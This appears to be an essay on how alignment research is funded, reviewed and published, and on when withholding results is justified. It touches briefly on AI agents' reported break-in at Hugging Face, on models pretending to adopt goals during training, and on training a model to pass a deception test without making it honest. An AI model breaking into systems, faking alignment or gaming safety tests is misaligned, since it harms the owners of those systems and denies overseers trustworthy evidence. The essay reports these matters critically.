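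Wentworth's career is a partial counterexample, since he received his large award from the Survival and Flourishing Fund after the post appeared. But he had already spent years explaining his approach in public, so his case mainly suggests that funders will support work on hard problems when the researcher writes well and often. It is less encouraging for researchers who work on hard problems but share little of their work publicly.

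These are all arguments and impressions, and the few numbers in the discussion are guesses. One participant claimed, adding "citation needed", that more than 90% of the money goes to people who don't seriously claim their research would plausibly stop AI from killing everyone. Another thought that about 90% of the alignment researchers they knew were doing work that looked good by that standard. Funders could gather better evidence by asking experts to rate each project's difficulty and importance when it starts, then checking their own records to see which projects they renewed.

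*What just happened?*, an essay by a former OpenAI researcher, describes a related problem with how alignment researchers justify their work. Many appeal to its likely effect on the future, but the future could go in so many ways that almost any project helps in some of them. Outside incentives can then lead people to dwell on the scenarios that suit them. The essay is mostly about AI companies, but the same reasoning applies to an independent researcher deciding whether to publish a risky result. If next year's rent depends on publishing, the scenarios in which publication does no harm will probably seem more convincing than they should.

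### Forum posts and peer review

In most sciences, a journal or conference sends a paper to other researchers, who look for mistakes and recommend whether to publish it. Many alignment researchers skip this and post their results on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, its more selective offshoot.

Speed is the main reason alignment researchers choose forum posts over conference papers. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Hobbhahn says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compares to three years in other fields. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, says that someone who expects AI to take off within two years may not want to spend time writing papers. For a researcher on a six-month grant, three months is also all the time available before the next application. A forum post can appear the day it is finished, and many people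 who assess alignment grants read the forum.

Peer review in machine learning also has problems. Reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and enough of them now have chatbots do their reviews that ICML, a major conference, has condemned the practice. Machine learning researchers of all kinds post papers online before peer review, and most people have already seen the important ones by the time of the conference. Alignment researchers are therefore less unusual in this than a comparison with biology or medicine would suggest.

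In 2023, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote about why safety researchers outside universities said they avoided machine learning conferences and journals. According to Transformer, they told him that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write papers for these venues, and were too busy. None of these reasons concerns dangerous information, and the researchers were willing to publish for a small audience.

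This has drawbacks. Some academics who study language complain that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, keep rediscovering existing methods because they don't engage with academic conferences. Transformer also cites a paper that compares research on scheming AI with studies of ape language 50 years ago, in which researchers who badly wanted to find language saw it where it wasn't. The paper warns that a small, close-knit group that already expects AI to go rogue could make the same mistake. An outside reviewer might catch it, whereas forum commenters often share the author's assumptions.

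Forums provide a different kind of scrutiny. Readers criticized Wentworth's post publicly and at length, and their comments stay attached to it, while readers never see most academic reviewers' comments. But forum users choose what to comment on. The critical reviewer guessed that the post had earned its 328 points because it was provocative, and a careful but dull post that contains an error may get no attention.

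The Transformer article relies on interviews and examples, and does not compare the error rates of forum posts and reviewed papers. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds much of the field that the article criticises, so the funding doesn't seem to have softened the criticism.

Where independent researchers publish also affects who can fund them. A good forum post impresses people who already understand alignment, such as the evaluators at Lightcone Commons. A government programme or a donor from finance may find it hard to tell a good post from a bad one, but will recognise a paper at a well-known conference. If researchers publish only on forums, mainly a small group of funders can judge their work.

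### A first count of independent checks

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) has started to measure how well alignment researchers check their claims. The planned study will randomly sample at least 30 papers, with two people coding each one. So far Navaie has published a pilot, for which Navaie alone coded ten papers.

Four of the ten papers were about reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of the models' answers. Three were about safety testing and red-teaming, in which researchers try to make a model misbehave. Two were about interpretability, and one was about robustness, meaning how well systems handle unusual or hostile inputs. Navaie answered five yes-or-no questions about each paper.

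| What the paper had to do | Papers that did it, out of 10 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Discuss remaining risks or uncertainty | 9 | 59.6% to 98.2% |
| Report worst-case or adversarial results | 4 | 16.8% to 68.7% |
| Meet the standard for transparency | 1 | 1.8% to 40.4% |
| Meet the standard for complete reporting | 1 | 1.8% to 40.4% |
| Cite independent verification of its central claim | 0 | 0% to 27.8% |

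To count as independently verified, a paper had to cite a replication by another team, an outside audit or an external red-team study. None of the papers did, but the interval in the last row means the true share could still be quite large. If 27.8% of all alignment papers cited such a check, a random sample of ten would contain no papers that did about 4% of the time.

Navaie concludes that independent verification cannot be common in alignment research. This is probably true, but the pilot is weak evidence for it. Only one person coded the sample, so we don't know whether a second reader would have given the same answers. The sample also has no category for the sort of theory that Wentworth wants more of, so we can learn little from it about that work.

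The verification question is also hard for any new paper to pass. Other teams usually replicate a result after it is published, so the original paper can't cite a replication unless its authors arranged one in advance. A better test would look for replications published in the following two or three years. The pilot also has no comparison group from the rest of machine learning, where Navaie says independent replication is uncommon too. It therefore can't show that alignment researchers check one another's work less than other machine learning researchers do, or that grants or forums are the cause.

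An independent researcher has little reason to spend a short grant checking someone else's work. A successful replication adds one line to an application, and a failed one may offend someone who advises the funder. Navaie proposes bounties for replications and career credit for people who find flaws, and would let researchers withhold hazardous details under set rules. A funder could try bounties cheaply, since $25,000 would pay someone for about three months, which is probably enough to repeat many small experiments.

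### What companies let their employees publish

Salaried researchers don't need to publish papers to earn a living, and their colleagues can see good work that isn't shared outside the company. But company review limits what they publish.

A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. Most comments from outside the research team were about appearances rather than whether the work was sound. Claims about AI's benefits faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides, and researchers learned to avoid projects they didn't expect to get through the review. In this account, the review, like a grant deadline, discourages some projects before anyone starts them.

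Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) that people trying to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI faced a "chilling effect", and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish. In 2025, four people told WIRED that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the economic harms of AI. According to Gizmodo, Tom Cunningham, a departing researcher, wrote in an internal message that the economics team was more or less working as the company's advocacy arm. OpenAI responded that it had only widened the team's scope (quoted in beSpacific, *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*).

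Most of these sources are anonymous or left OpenAI in disagreement, and nobody outside the company has counted how many papers it blocked or changed. OpenAI also discloses some very embarrassing facts, such as its AI agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. But accounts from several years agree with one another, and a company with products to sell would very likely do some of this.

Company review could in principle also stop papers that would help other developers build dangerous systems. But staff screening for bad publicity or leaked trade secrets will often block different papers than an alignment researcher worried about safety would. They might approve a positive paper on training models more efficiently and delay one showing that a safeguard fails.

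Some restrictions last after the job ends. In October 2026 Andreas Kirsch, who had just resigned from Google DeepMind, published a clause from a 2024 agreement that barred him from ever criticising Google. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that dozens of British staff joined an internal discussion about the clause. A Google executive told them that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. Google dropped the post-employment part for new hires but left existing contracts unchanged. British law overrides such clauses when someone discloses a crime or a danger to health and safety in the public interest. It is less clear that the law would protect a former employee who only argued that Google's alignment research was poor.

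### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The dispute was about private contact with outside researchers, not a paper, but it bears on how freely employees can discuss unpublished work.

All three worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had led an influential 2025 paper on monitoring chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Korbak was also OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and was investigating the Hugging Face break-in.

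On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal investigation, security staff asked three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing Signal messages to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. OpenAI fired all three a week later.

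OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company adds that the investigation found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described in public. It says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

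The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details. He said talking to METR was his job. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes Balesni as saying that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Balesni told the Journal that he had permission to speak to Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from a proposal before sharing it.

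By contrast, Wang told the Journal that OpenAI's stated reason in her case was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She said she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, and that she had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem.

Outsiders can't settle this, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence and the researchers say they never received a written explanation. A leak investigation is a normal response to a leak, and OpenAI had let its staff criticise it in public. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes an earlier post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. But the company dismissed three prominent internal critics at once and named no document or secret that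 any of them had passed on. Greenblatt denies being The Information's source, and the three deny it too in an open letter, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

The effect on other employees may not depend on who is right. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. He is not neutral, but people who don't know which conversation led to their colleagues losing their jobs will probably talk less. An independent researcher can send a sensitive draft to Greenblatt or anyone else for a second opinion without asking permission. But most independent researchers could never have seen the records that Korbak was helping METR examine.

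The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from outside evaluators. So far it hasn't, and in November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz objects that the agreements give the evaluators less access than the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

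Apollo's terms with OpenAI, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, show how much an outsider working inside a company can publish about it. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two reports, even evidence that supports a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may, however, tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

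## The argument for withholding some alignment research

An independent researcher who withholds a paper, unlike a company's reviewers, probably fears that publishing it would make dangerous AI easier to build. For this fear to justify secrecy, the result must help people build more capable AI or misuse it, and faster progress must be bad for safety. Publishing must also give the result to people who would not soon have found it themselves. Finally, the harm must outweigh the good that other alignment researchers would do with the result. Two people who disagree only on this last point can make opposite decisions.

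*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) points out that a general idea can be dangerous even without detailed data such as a virus's genome. An expert might need only the idea of using nuclear fission in a bomb to work out the details. Discussing an idea that is already public can also do harm, because someone looking for a weapon has many possibilities to consider and a warning narrows the search. In alignment research, the detailed data might be code, and the general idea might be that a certain change to training works. A respected researcher could draw attention to a known method just by praising a forgotten paper.

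Bostrom also explains how inventing faster can hurt the inventor. Suppose a country is far ahead in military technology, but its rivals can always copy its previous generation of weapons. If it invents faster, its rivals also advance faster, and everyone gets more destructive weapons sooner. A safety-minded AI developer whose discoveries leak could have the same problem.

But Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, because information brings large benefits and ignorance has its own dangers. Suppression can also backfire. For example, the rather dull memoir *Spycatcher* became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Bostrom adds that secrecy has often served the interests of those who keep the secrets. Independent alignment researchers have little power to protect, but one who says their best work is too dangerous to show anyone may be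 hiding weak work.

### Openness and the race to build advanced AI

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) applies this thinking to AI. Bostrom expects openness to do mostly good in the short term, because useful methods spread easily and researchers duplicate less work. In the long term, he worries that openness would make the race between developers closer. If they all have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be near the front.

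Suppose a developer has nearly finished a very powerful system and needs six more months to make it safe. It can take that time if it has a year's lead, but with only a month's lead, waiting means letting a less careful competitor go first. A close race also discourages safety methods that make a system slower or less capable.

Bostrom considers this a bigger problem than the extra speed, because slightly more openness would probably change the pace of AI development only modestly. Faster progress could still hurt safety, since safety researchers already share much of their work and so gain less from greater general openness than capabilities researchers do.

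These arguments don't apply to pure safety research. Bostrom calls openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good" as long as it doesn't reveal too much about other things. He also gives a good reason why alignment researchers in particular need outside critics. Developers constantly get objective feedback on what their systems can do but much less on whether those systems are safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety. The dispute is therefore mostly about how often alignment research also reveals ways to make AI more capable.

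The case for withholding research may also get stronger as advanced AI gets closer. When advanced AI is far away, a discovery will probably have spread by the time it matters, whether or not its author publishes it. Bostrom therefore thought that early openness might do little harm.

### A test for publication

A researcher who cares only about safety should publish when

**expected gain in safety > expected cost of acceleration + expected cost of misuse**

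where all three terms compare publishing with staying silent. The cost of acceleration is the number of days by which publication brings dangerous AI closer, multiplied by the harm from losing each day.

Publishing a result lets other people do more than use it directly. They can also find mistakes in it, build on it, learn the subject from it and avoid repeating the work. Suppose five researchers each spend three months on the same idea, which doesn't work. If the first had published the failure before the others began, the other four would have saved a year of work in total, worth about $100,000 at the Long-Term Future Fund's typical rate.

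As an example of the whole test, suppose a researcher has found a way to detect deception in AI models that also makes training slightly cheaper. Publishing it would bring dangerous AI one day closer, and nobody could misuse it in any other way. To estimate the harm from losing a day, we can use a guess from a commenter on Nate Soares's post *a note about differential technological development*. The commenter thought that doubling the time between understanding roughly how to build human-level AI and having strongly superhuman AI might improve humanity's prospects by 0.5% to 1%.

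If we take the lower figure to mean half a percentage point of catastrophe risk, losing one day out of ten years adds about 2 in a million to the risk. Losing one day out of two years adds about 10 in a million, because the day is a larger share of the time left. The gains in the table are made up. They assume the method does more good if alignment is fairly easy, since methods like it might then be most of what people need.

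| Chances in a million of preventing or causing a catastrophe | Gain from publishing | Cost if ten years remain | Cost if two years remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is fairly easy | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| Alignment is hard | 5 | 2 | 10 |

The researcher should publish in all four cases except the one where alignment is hard and only two years remain. If the loss from publishing were three days instead of one, the researcher should publish only if alignment is fairly easy and ten years remain. Nobody can measure the effect of a paper to within two days, so researchers will often decide whether to publish based on their general beliefs about AI, before they look closely at the result.

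*Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* argues that more investment in language models now will significantly slow progress later, which is a reason to think acceleration does less harm than it appears to. This could happen if, for example, developers use up the easy improvements sooner. If later delays cancelled half of the acceleration, the harm in the table's worst case would fall from 10 to 5 and equal the gain. The post strongly discourages people from deliberately speeding up AI agents for the sake of safety, so it mainly supports worrying less about acceleration as a side effect.

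### Safety work that takes many years

Soares rejects the common argument that a piece of research is worth publishing if it advances alignment more than it advances capabilities. He thinks this usually compares the wrong things, because some alignment work takes many years no matter how many people work on it.

In his simplified example, aligning a human-level AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that people can do at the same time, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 come in four pieces that each take 25 years from start to finish. If such an AI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years is fatal, even if doing so somehow completes the other 900 person-years of work.

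Soares expects theoretical work to be the slow kind, because a field may have to replace its basic concepts several times. Studying the behaviour of current models is easier to divide among many people. A result about current models could therefore look very useful and still do more harm than good. If the need for slow theoretical work made each lost day three times as harmful, publishing would also be a mistake in the case in the table above where alignment is hard and ten years remain.

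The example depends heavily on when AI arrives, because losing two years matters only if AI would otherwise have arrived between 25 and 27 years from now. If AI is ten years away, the 25-year projects fail anyway, and if it is 40 years away, they succeed anyway. Someone who is nearly certain that AI will arrive within ten years should therefore find the example a poor reason for secrecy. Soares partly answers this objection by saying that he expects less time than in the example, but thinks humanity probably has more time in the futures that go well. The real division between fast and slow work is also much less sharp than in his example.

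His commenters raised other doubts. One suggested that alignment may not need a complete theory, because researchers might find rough methods that work on the next generation of AI, then use those systems to help align the generation after. Another asked whether building advanced AI also involves slow steps. If it does, and safety researchers speed up only the parts many people already work on, they don't bring dangerous AI much closer. This commenter guessed that Soares thinks few slow steps remain.

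Soares still wants many more people to work on the theory of agents and goals, even though he thinks this might lead to capabilities advances too. But he wants them to avoid publishing any large advance that would be especially likely to bring dangerous AI closer.

### Partial solutions and false confidence

A safety result could do harm even if it doesn't make AI more capable. Suppose a researcher works out how to describe the right goals to an AI system but can't tell whether the system has adopted them or is only pretending to during training. A company that doesn't take the risk of pretence seriously might think the problem is solved and release a dangerous system. In a forum discussion of this worry, one alignment researcher argued that a researcher with such a partial solution might do better to hide it.

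Publishing the solution with a description of its flaws helps less than it might seem to, because a company that doubts AI systems will ever pretend won't be alarmed to read that the method can't detect pretence.

A stronger reply in the same discussion was that the leading companies will build powerful AI whether or not they have a good safety method. If so, a partial solution probably makes things safer on average, and hiding it doesn't give the companies a better one. Hiding partial solutions also means that someone has to find the complete solution alone and without criticism. The researcher who raised the worry largely accepted this, but still saw a case for showing some results to between five and 20 people first.

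### When any one person can publish

Several people often know the same result. Suppose that 20 researchers have each discovered something that would do more harm than good if published. They are all honest and careful, and each has only a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. If their judgements are independent, the chance that all 20 stay silent is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so there is a 64% chance that at least one of them publishes.

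When several people can each publish a harmful result, the most optimistic one decides whether it is released, even if the group's average judgment is very good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. If each of N people independently has a probability p of wrongly deciding to publish, the chance of release is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. In their model, each person sees the true value of publishing plus a random error. If the harm is only as large as a typical error, each person has a 16% chance of missing it, and a group of four has about a 50% chance of releasing the result.

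The 64% is probably too high for alignment researchers, because they read the same forums and will often make the same mistakes. If all 20 always reached the same judgement, the chance of release would be 5%.

Bostrom and his co-authors give the example of Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could cause an enormous explosion. Rotblat at first decided to tell nobody, but other scientists had made similar discoveries. When war broke out, he decided that a German bomb was the greater danger and told colleagues, which started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, believing he had overestimated the German threat.

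Requiring every co-author to agree before publishing makes harmful publication less likely, but by the same arithmetic it can also keep good research secret. If five co-authors can each veto a paper that the world would benefit from, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly objecting, there is a 23% chance that at least one of them blocks it.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should share their reasoning, hold a vote, or follow an institution that already has rules for such cases. If they can't talk to one another, each should ask how good publishing would look if everyone else had decided against it. If each of the 20 researchers asked two colleagues and followed the majority of the three, the chance of release would fall from 64% to about 14%, again assuming independent judgements. But up to 40 more people would then know the result.

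*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people already conform too much. It cites Ignaz Semmelweis, Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman, who did great good by acting against the people around them. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that the historical record doesn't clearly favour conformity, though they suspect we remember lone rebels' successes better than their failures. Critics of the objection reply that a mistake with modern technology may be impossible to undo.

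Both sides could be right about different decisions. Someone who wants to expose a company's dangerous behaviour faces strong pressure to keep quiet, and a rule in favour of conformity would add to it. Extra caution makes more sense for a researcher with a new technical result, who usually faces pressure to publish because doing so will help them get their next grant.

### How long a secret lasts

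When a group agrees to keep a result private, it stays private only if no member leaks it. The table shows the chance of this, assuming members act independently.

| Chance that each person keeps the secret | 5 people | 10 people | 30 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 74% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 21% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 4% |

Thirty fairly reliable people will therefore probably leak a secret that five of them would probably have kept, so a researcher should count every extra reader as an added risk. Secrecy can still help when it eventually fails, because a leak after a year still delays the harm by a year, and people may leak a vague idea without the details that make it work.

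Many leaks will come from people who don't think they are leaking anything. *Don’t Share Information Exfohazardous on Others’ AI-Risk Models* points out that alignment researchers disagree so much about what is dangerous that one person's most worrying discovery can look trivial or plainly wrong to another. The second person might then write a public post refuting it. If everyone feels free to do this, researchers will either leak dangerous ideas or stop talking to anyone who disagrees with them.

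The post proposes that people should keep such a secret even if they think it is harmless, unless they already knew it or later discover it on their own. One commenter noted that this is how people normally treat secrets. The author agreed but thought the rule worth stating because people may feel that a claim about the world belongs to nobody. The exception for later discoveries is hard to apply, since someone who has heard an idea may unconsciously steer their research towards it and then believe they found it independently.

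### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

The harm from misuse in the publication test depends on who can use the result and what they can do with it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists factors that determine whether publishing research helps attackers or defenders more.

| Factor | Attackers gain more when | Defenders gain more when |
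|---|---|---|
| Getting the knowledge anyway | They could not discover it or get it from one another | They would not have discovered it or noticed the threat |
| Being able to use it | The paper contains nearly everything they need | They have the skill to turn it into protection |
| People working on a defence | Few people respond to the paper | Many people respond |
| Whether a defence exists | The weakness is fundamental | A small change removes it |
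| Spreading the defence | Many people must change their habits or equipment | One organisation can protect everyone |

Publishing a software flaw usually helps defenders, because a company can often write a fix within weeks and send it to every user over the internet. Computer security researchers therefore have good reason to publish flaws after a short delay. In 2003, one of them did the same with a flaw in the master-key systems of large buildings. Locksmiths called this irresponsible, because the only complete fix was to replace physical locks one building at a time.

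Shevlane and Dafoe argue that the weaknesses AI exploits are often like flaws in physical locks, which a software update cannot fix. For example, criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising one another by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing does in computer security.

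They also find that publication most helps people of middling ability, since the weakest can't use a result and the strongest could have discovered it themselves. Publishing a deep insight helps strong research teams that narrowly missed it, while publishing code helps less skilled people and publishing a trained model helps those who can't afford to train one. A researcher could therefore publish an insight without the code to reduce the risk from less skilled people, but this would do little to slow a leading AI company.

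Most worries about alignment research concern careless developers, but the framework is mainly about deliberate attacks. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that the framework can also cover carelessness if we treat negligent users as the attackers. The best defence is then often to repair the technology itself, which alignment researchers are trying to do. This makes alignment research more likely than other AI research to favour defenders.

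Some safety tools can still help people get around them. "Defending Against Neural Fake News," which introduced Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, found that the articles that got past Grover's detector were harder for the detector to catch afterwards. A developer could similarly train a model against a published test for deception until the model passes, without making it honest.

The framework leaves out the benefits of publication unrelated to security, such as economic growth, scientific progress and the public's ability to see what researchers are doing. Shevlane and Dafoe acknowledge that these benefits may outweigh the harm from misuse. An independent researcher who worries only about AI catastrophe may give them little weight, but a government funder probably will not.

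Another worry is that AI models trained on published safety research, such as forum posts about how an AI system might cheat or escape control, might become more likely to do these things. *consider keeping your threat models private* discusses this possibility but gives reasons to doubt it. In one set of experiments, further training reduced the effect of such documents. Training the model Claude on documents saying that it never cheats made it cheat less than a comparison model did. Many of the main threats may also be public already, in which case one more post would change little.

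### The case for publishing almost nothing

In *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, Leake (2024) goes much further than Soares. Leake thinks that almost any idea about AI could be dangerous if it spreads, and that trusted alignment researchers should discuss such ideas only in private.

Leake's main reason is that far more people, with far more resources, are trying to build superintelligence than to align it. A method that makes AI easier to understand or more helpful is useful to both groups. Alignment methods are also fragile, because someone who copies one with a few mistakes may get a dangerous system. Leake adds that sharing a harmful idea is still wrong when its effect is small or the idea is already public.

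The most common objection was that Leake overestimates how much ideas help capabilities. Commenters with machine learning experience said that the field has more ideas than anyone can test, that most of them fail, and that researchers at AI companies ignore a new idea unless it comes with strong experiments or a famous name. If this is right, a speculative forum post is nearly harmless, and the danger comes mainly from tested results, such as a trick shown to make training cheaper. One of these critics still thought that people should hesitate before publishing that kind of result.

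Obscurity may protect ideas less than it used to, though. One forum writer warns that companies could use AI models to search old posts for good ideas that were overlooked. But a model that can recognise and test a neglected idea can probably also come up with many ideas itself, so the old post may make little difference.

Another commenter reasoned that if capabilities researchers outnumber safety researchers by more than ten to one and the two groups are equally good, moving every safety researcher to capabilities work would speed up that work by less than 10%. The commenter supposed that ending publication might slow safety work by 50%.

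If publication made capabilities research 10% faster, dangerous AI would arrive in 91% of the time it would otherwise take, and safety researchers would get 91% as much work done before then. With secrecy they would have the full time but get only 50% as much done. Given a 10% speedup, secrecy is better only if it slows safety work by less than 9%. This assumes all safety work is equally easy to speed up, which Soares would reject. Leake replied that safety research can help capabilities out of proportion to its size, and gave the example of training models on human feedback, whose effect on AI development is disputed.

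Secrecy would probably slow safety work by much more than 9%, because it removes criticism. A researcher who is afraid to show or test an idea may keep thinking it is brilliant when a colleague could have quickly refuted it. This is less of a problem for capabilities researchers, who can often check an idea by seeing whether it improves a model's score. Secrecy would also make it harder to interest academics in alignment, and one commenter thought academics' support had been important for AI policy.

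Leake accepts that secrecy would make alignment harder but thinks the alternative is worse. When asked where researchers should share their work privately, Leake said no infrastructure existed for this and advised them to keep it to themselves. Researchers who have to renew a grant would find this advice hard to follow, and the field could lose the people who are most careful about publication.

In the comments, Leake described the more modest aim of making people consider whether to publish at all, and said that some kinds of research tend to be good to publish, including work on what goals an AI system should have. This version of the argument is much easier to defend. Under it, researchers would apply something like the publication test and be suspicious when the answer suits them.

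People who want to publish often say that someone else will soon find the same result anyway. If so, publishing does less harm, but it also does less good, because safety researchers would have had the result soon too. The argument favours publication only if developers would have found the result before safety researchers. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore the argument and ask what they would want the whole field to do. If ten groups each publish because they expect the others to, the result comes out even if none of them wanted it to.

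This rule makes sense for a community that can agree on how to behave, but it is less convincing for a lone researcher who knows a company will announce the same finding next month. The researcher can wait and work on something else, which does the world little harm but may hurt the researcher considerably if their next grant application is due before the company's announcement.

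## What published alignment research has done to AI development

Whether a result passes the publication test depends partly on how much it would speed up AI, which researchers can only guess in advance. The effect is a little easier to judge afterward. In a few cases, people have traced what happened after safety researchers developed or published something, but they still disagree about what would have happened otherwise.

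### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train one model to predict which answers people prefer, then train another to produce answers that the first one rates highly. This lets them teach qualities that people recognise easily but can't write down as rules, such as tact.

Paul Christiano, the early patron of independent researchers, began working on RLHF full-time at OpenAI in 2017. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he explains that he saw it as a first step towards more ambitious safety methods. One of these, debate between AI systems, also requires models to learn from human judgements, which many machine learning researchers then thought were too expensive to be practical. His colleagues finished a first RLHF project with language models in 2019. OpenAI later used the method to train ChatGPT, which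 came out in November 2022 and had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

All of this is well documented. The dispute is about how much sooner powerful AI will arrive as a result.

Christiano guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 sped up AI development by a few days in total. He argues that companies could have made a similar chatbot without RLHF by training a model to imitate good conversations, and that they would have developed RLHF themselves once it became valuable. In his view, starting early let safety researchers find out where the method fails and move on to harder problems. He also doubts that keeping AI bad at following instructions is a sensible way to slow its development, because people would underestimate the models and progress might later come in a sudden jump.

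Oliver Habryka, who heads Lightcone Infrastructure, was baffled to read this just after ChatGPT's success. He estimated that ChatGPT advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft, and he credited RLHF with at least half of that. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become. When they compared numbers, their estimates were closer than the argument had suggested.

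| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| How much sooner powerful AI arrives because of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |
| How much of this is due to RLHF | Little | At least half |

Habryka's figures imply that RLHF alone brought powerful AI at least four to eight weeks closer.

Neither Christiano nor Habryka had good evidence about what companies would have done without RLHF. OpenAI had trained one model to imitate highly rated answers and its successor with RLHF, and Christiano had seen comparisons in which the successor was only modestly better. But OpenAI may have changed other things between the two. Habryka cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot as an example of what happens without RLHF, because its aggressive behaviour in early 2023 made it a poor product. But it was a guess that Microsoft hadn't used RLHF, and another commenter thought the company had simply trained the chatbot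 badly.

Publication may not have mattered much here. OpenAI developed RLHF and used it in its own product, so it could have released ChatGPT without publishing a paper on the method. Habryka also claimed that no other company focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF training by then, except Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. If he is right, ChatGPT's popularity did more to spread RLHF than years of published papers. The case is therefore a better warning for a safety researcher considering a job at an AI company than for an independent researcher deciding whether to post a result.

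### Interpretability and a cheaper kind of language model

Published interpretability research has clearly influenced capabilities in at least one case. In 2022, Anthropic researchers described induction heads, parts of a language model that complete repeated patterns. If a text mentions Harriet Tubman and "Harriet" appears again, an induction head finds what followed it the first time and copies "Tubman".

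Most language models use attention, which compares each word with the words before it, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. State space models avoid this by keeping a running summary of the text, but in 2022 they were noticeably worse at language. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used the idea behind induction heads to find out why. In their first test, a model had to read 30 symbols and recall the one that had followed a special marker. In a second, related test, it had to remember several pairs of symbols.

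| Test | Random guessing | Two earlier state space models | The new design, H3 | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall what followed the marker | 5% | 36% and 7% | 100% | 100% |
| Recall the other half of a pair | 25% | 86% and 78% | 99.8% | 100% |

Fu and colleagues designed H3 to pass these tests, and it also predicted ordinary text better than earlier state space models. A small H3 model had a prediction error of 21.0, compared with 24.0 for the better of those earlier models and 20.6 for a standard model. A hybrid that kept two layers of attention did best, at 19.6.

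Anthropic's research clearly influenced the design. Fu and colleagues might have found the weakness without it, since their second test, which came from other work, also showed a gap. But the first test made the gap much more obvious.

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* is a forum post about H3. Its author doubted that H3 would bring powerful AI much closer, but came to think that most good interpretability research should not be published, because a better understanding of AI systems will also help people improve them. Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, replied that earlier capabilities papers had also credited interpretability research, and that as far as he knew, none of their ideas had improved the leading models.

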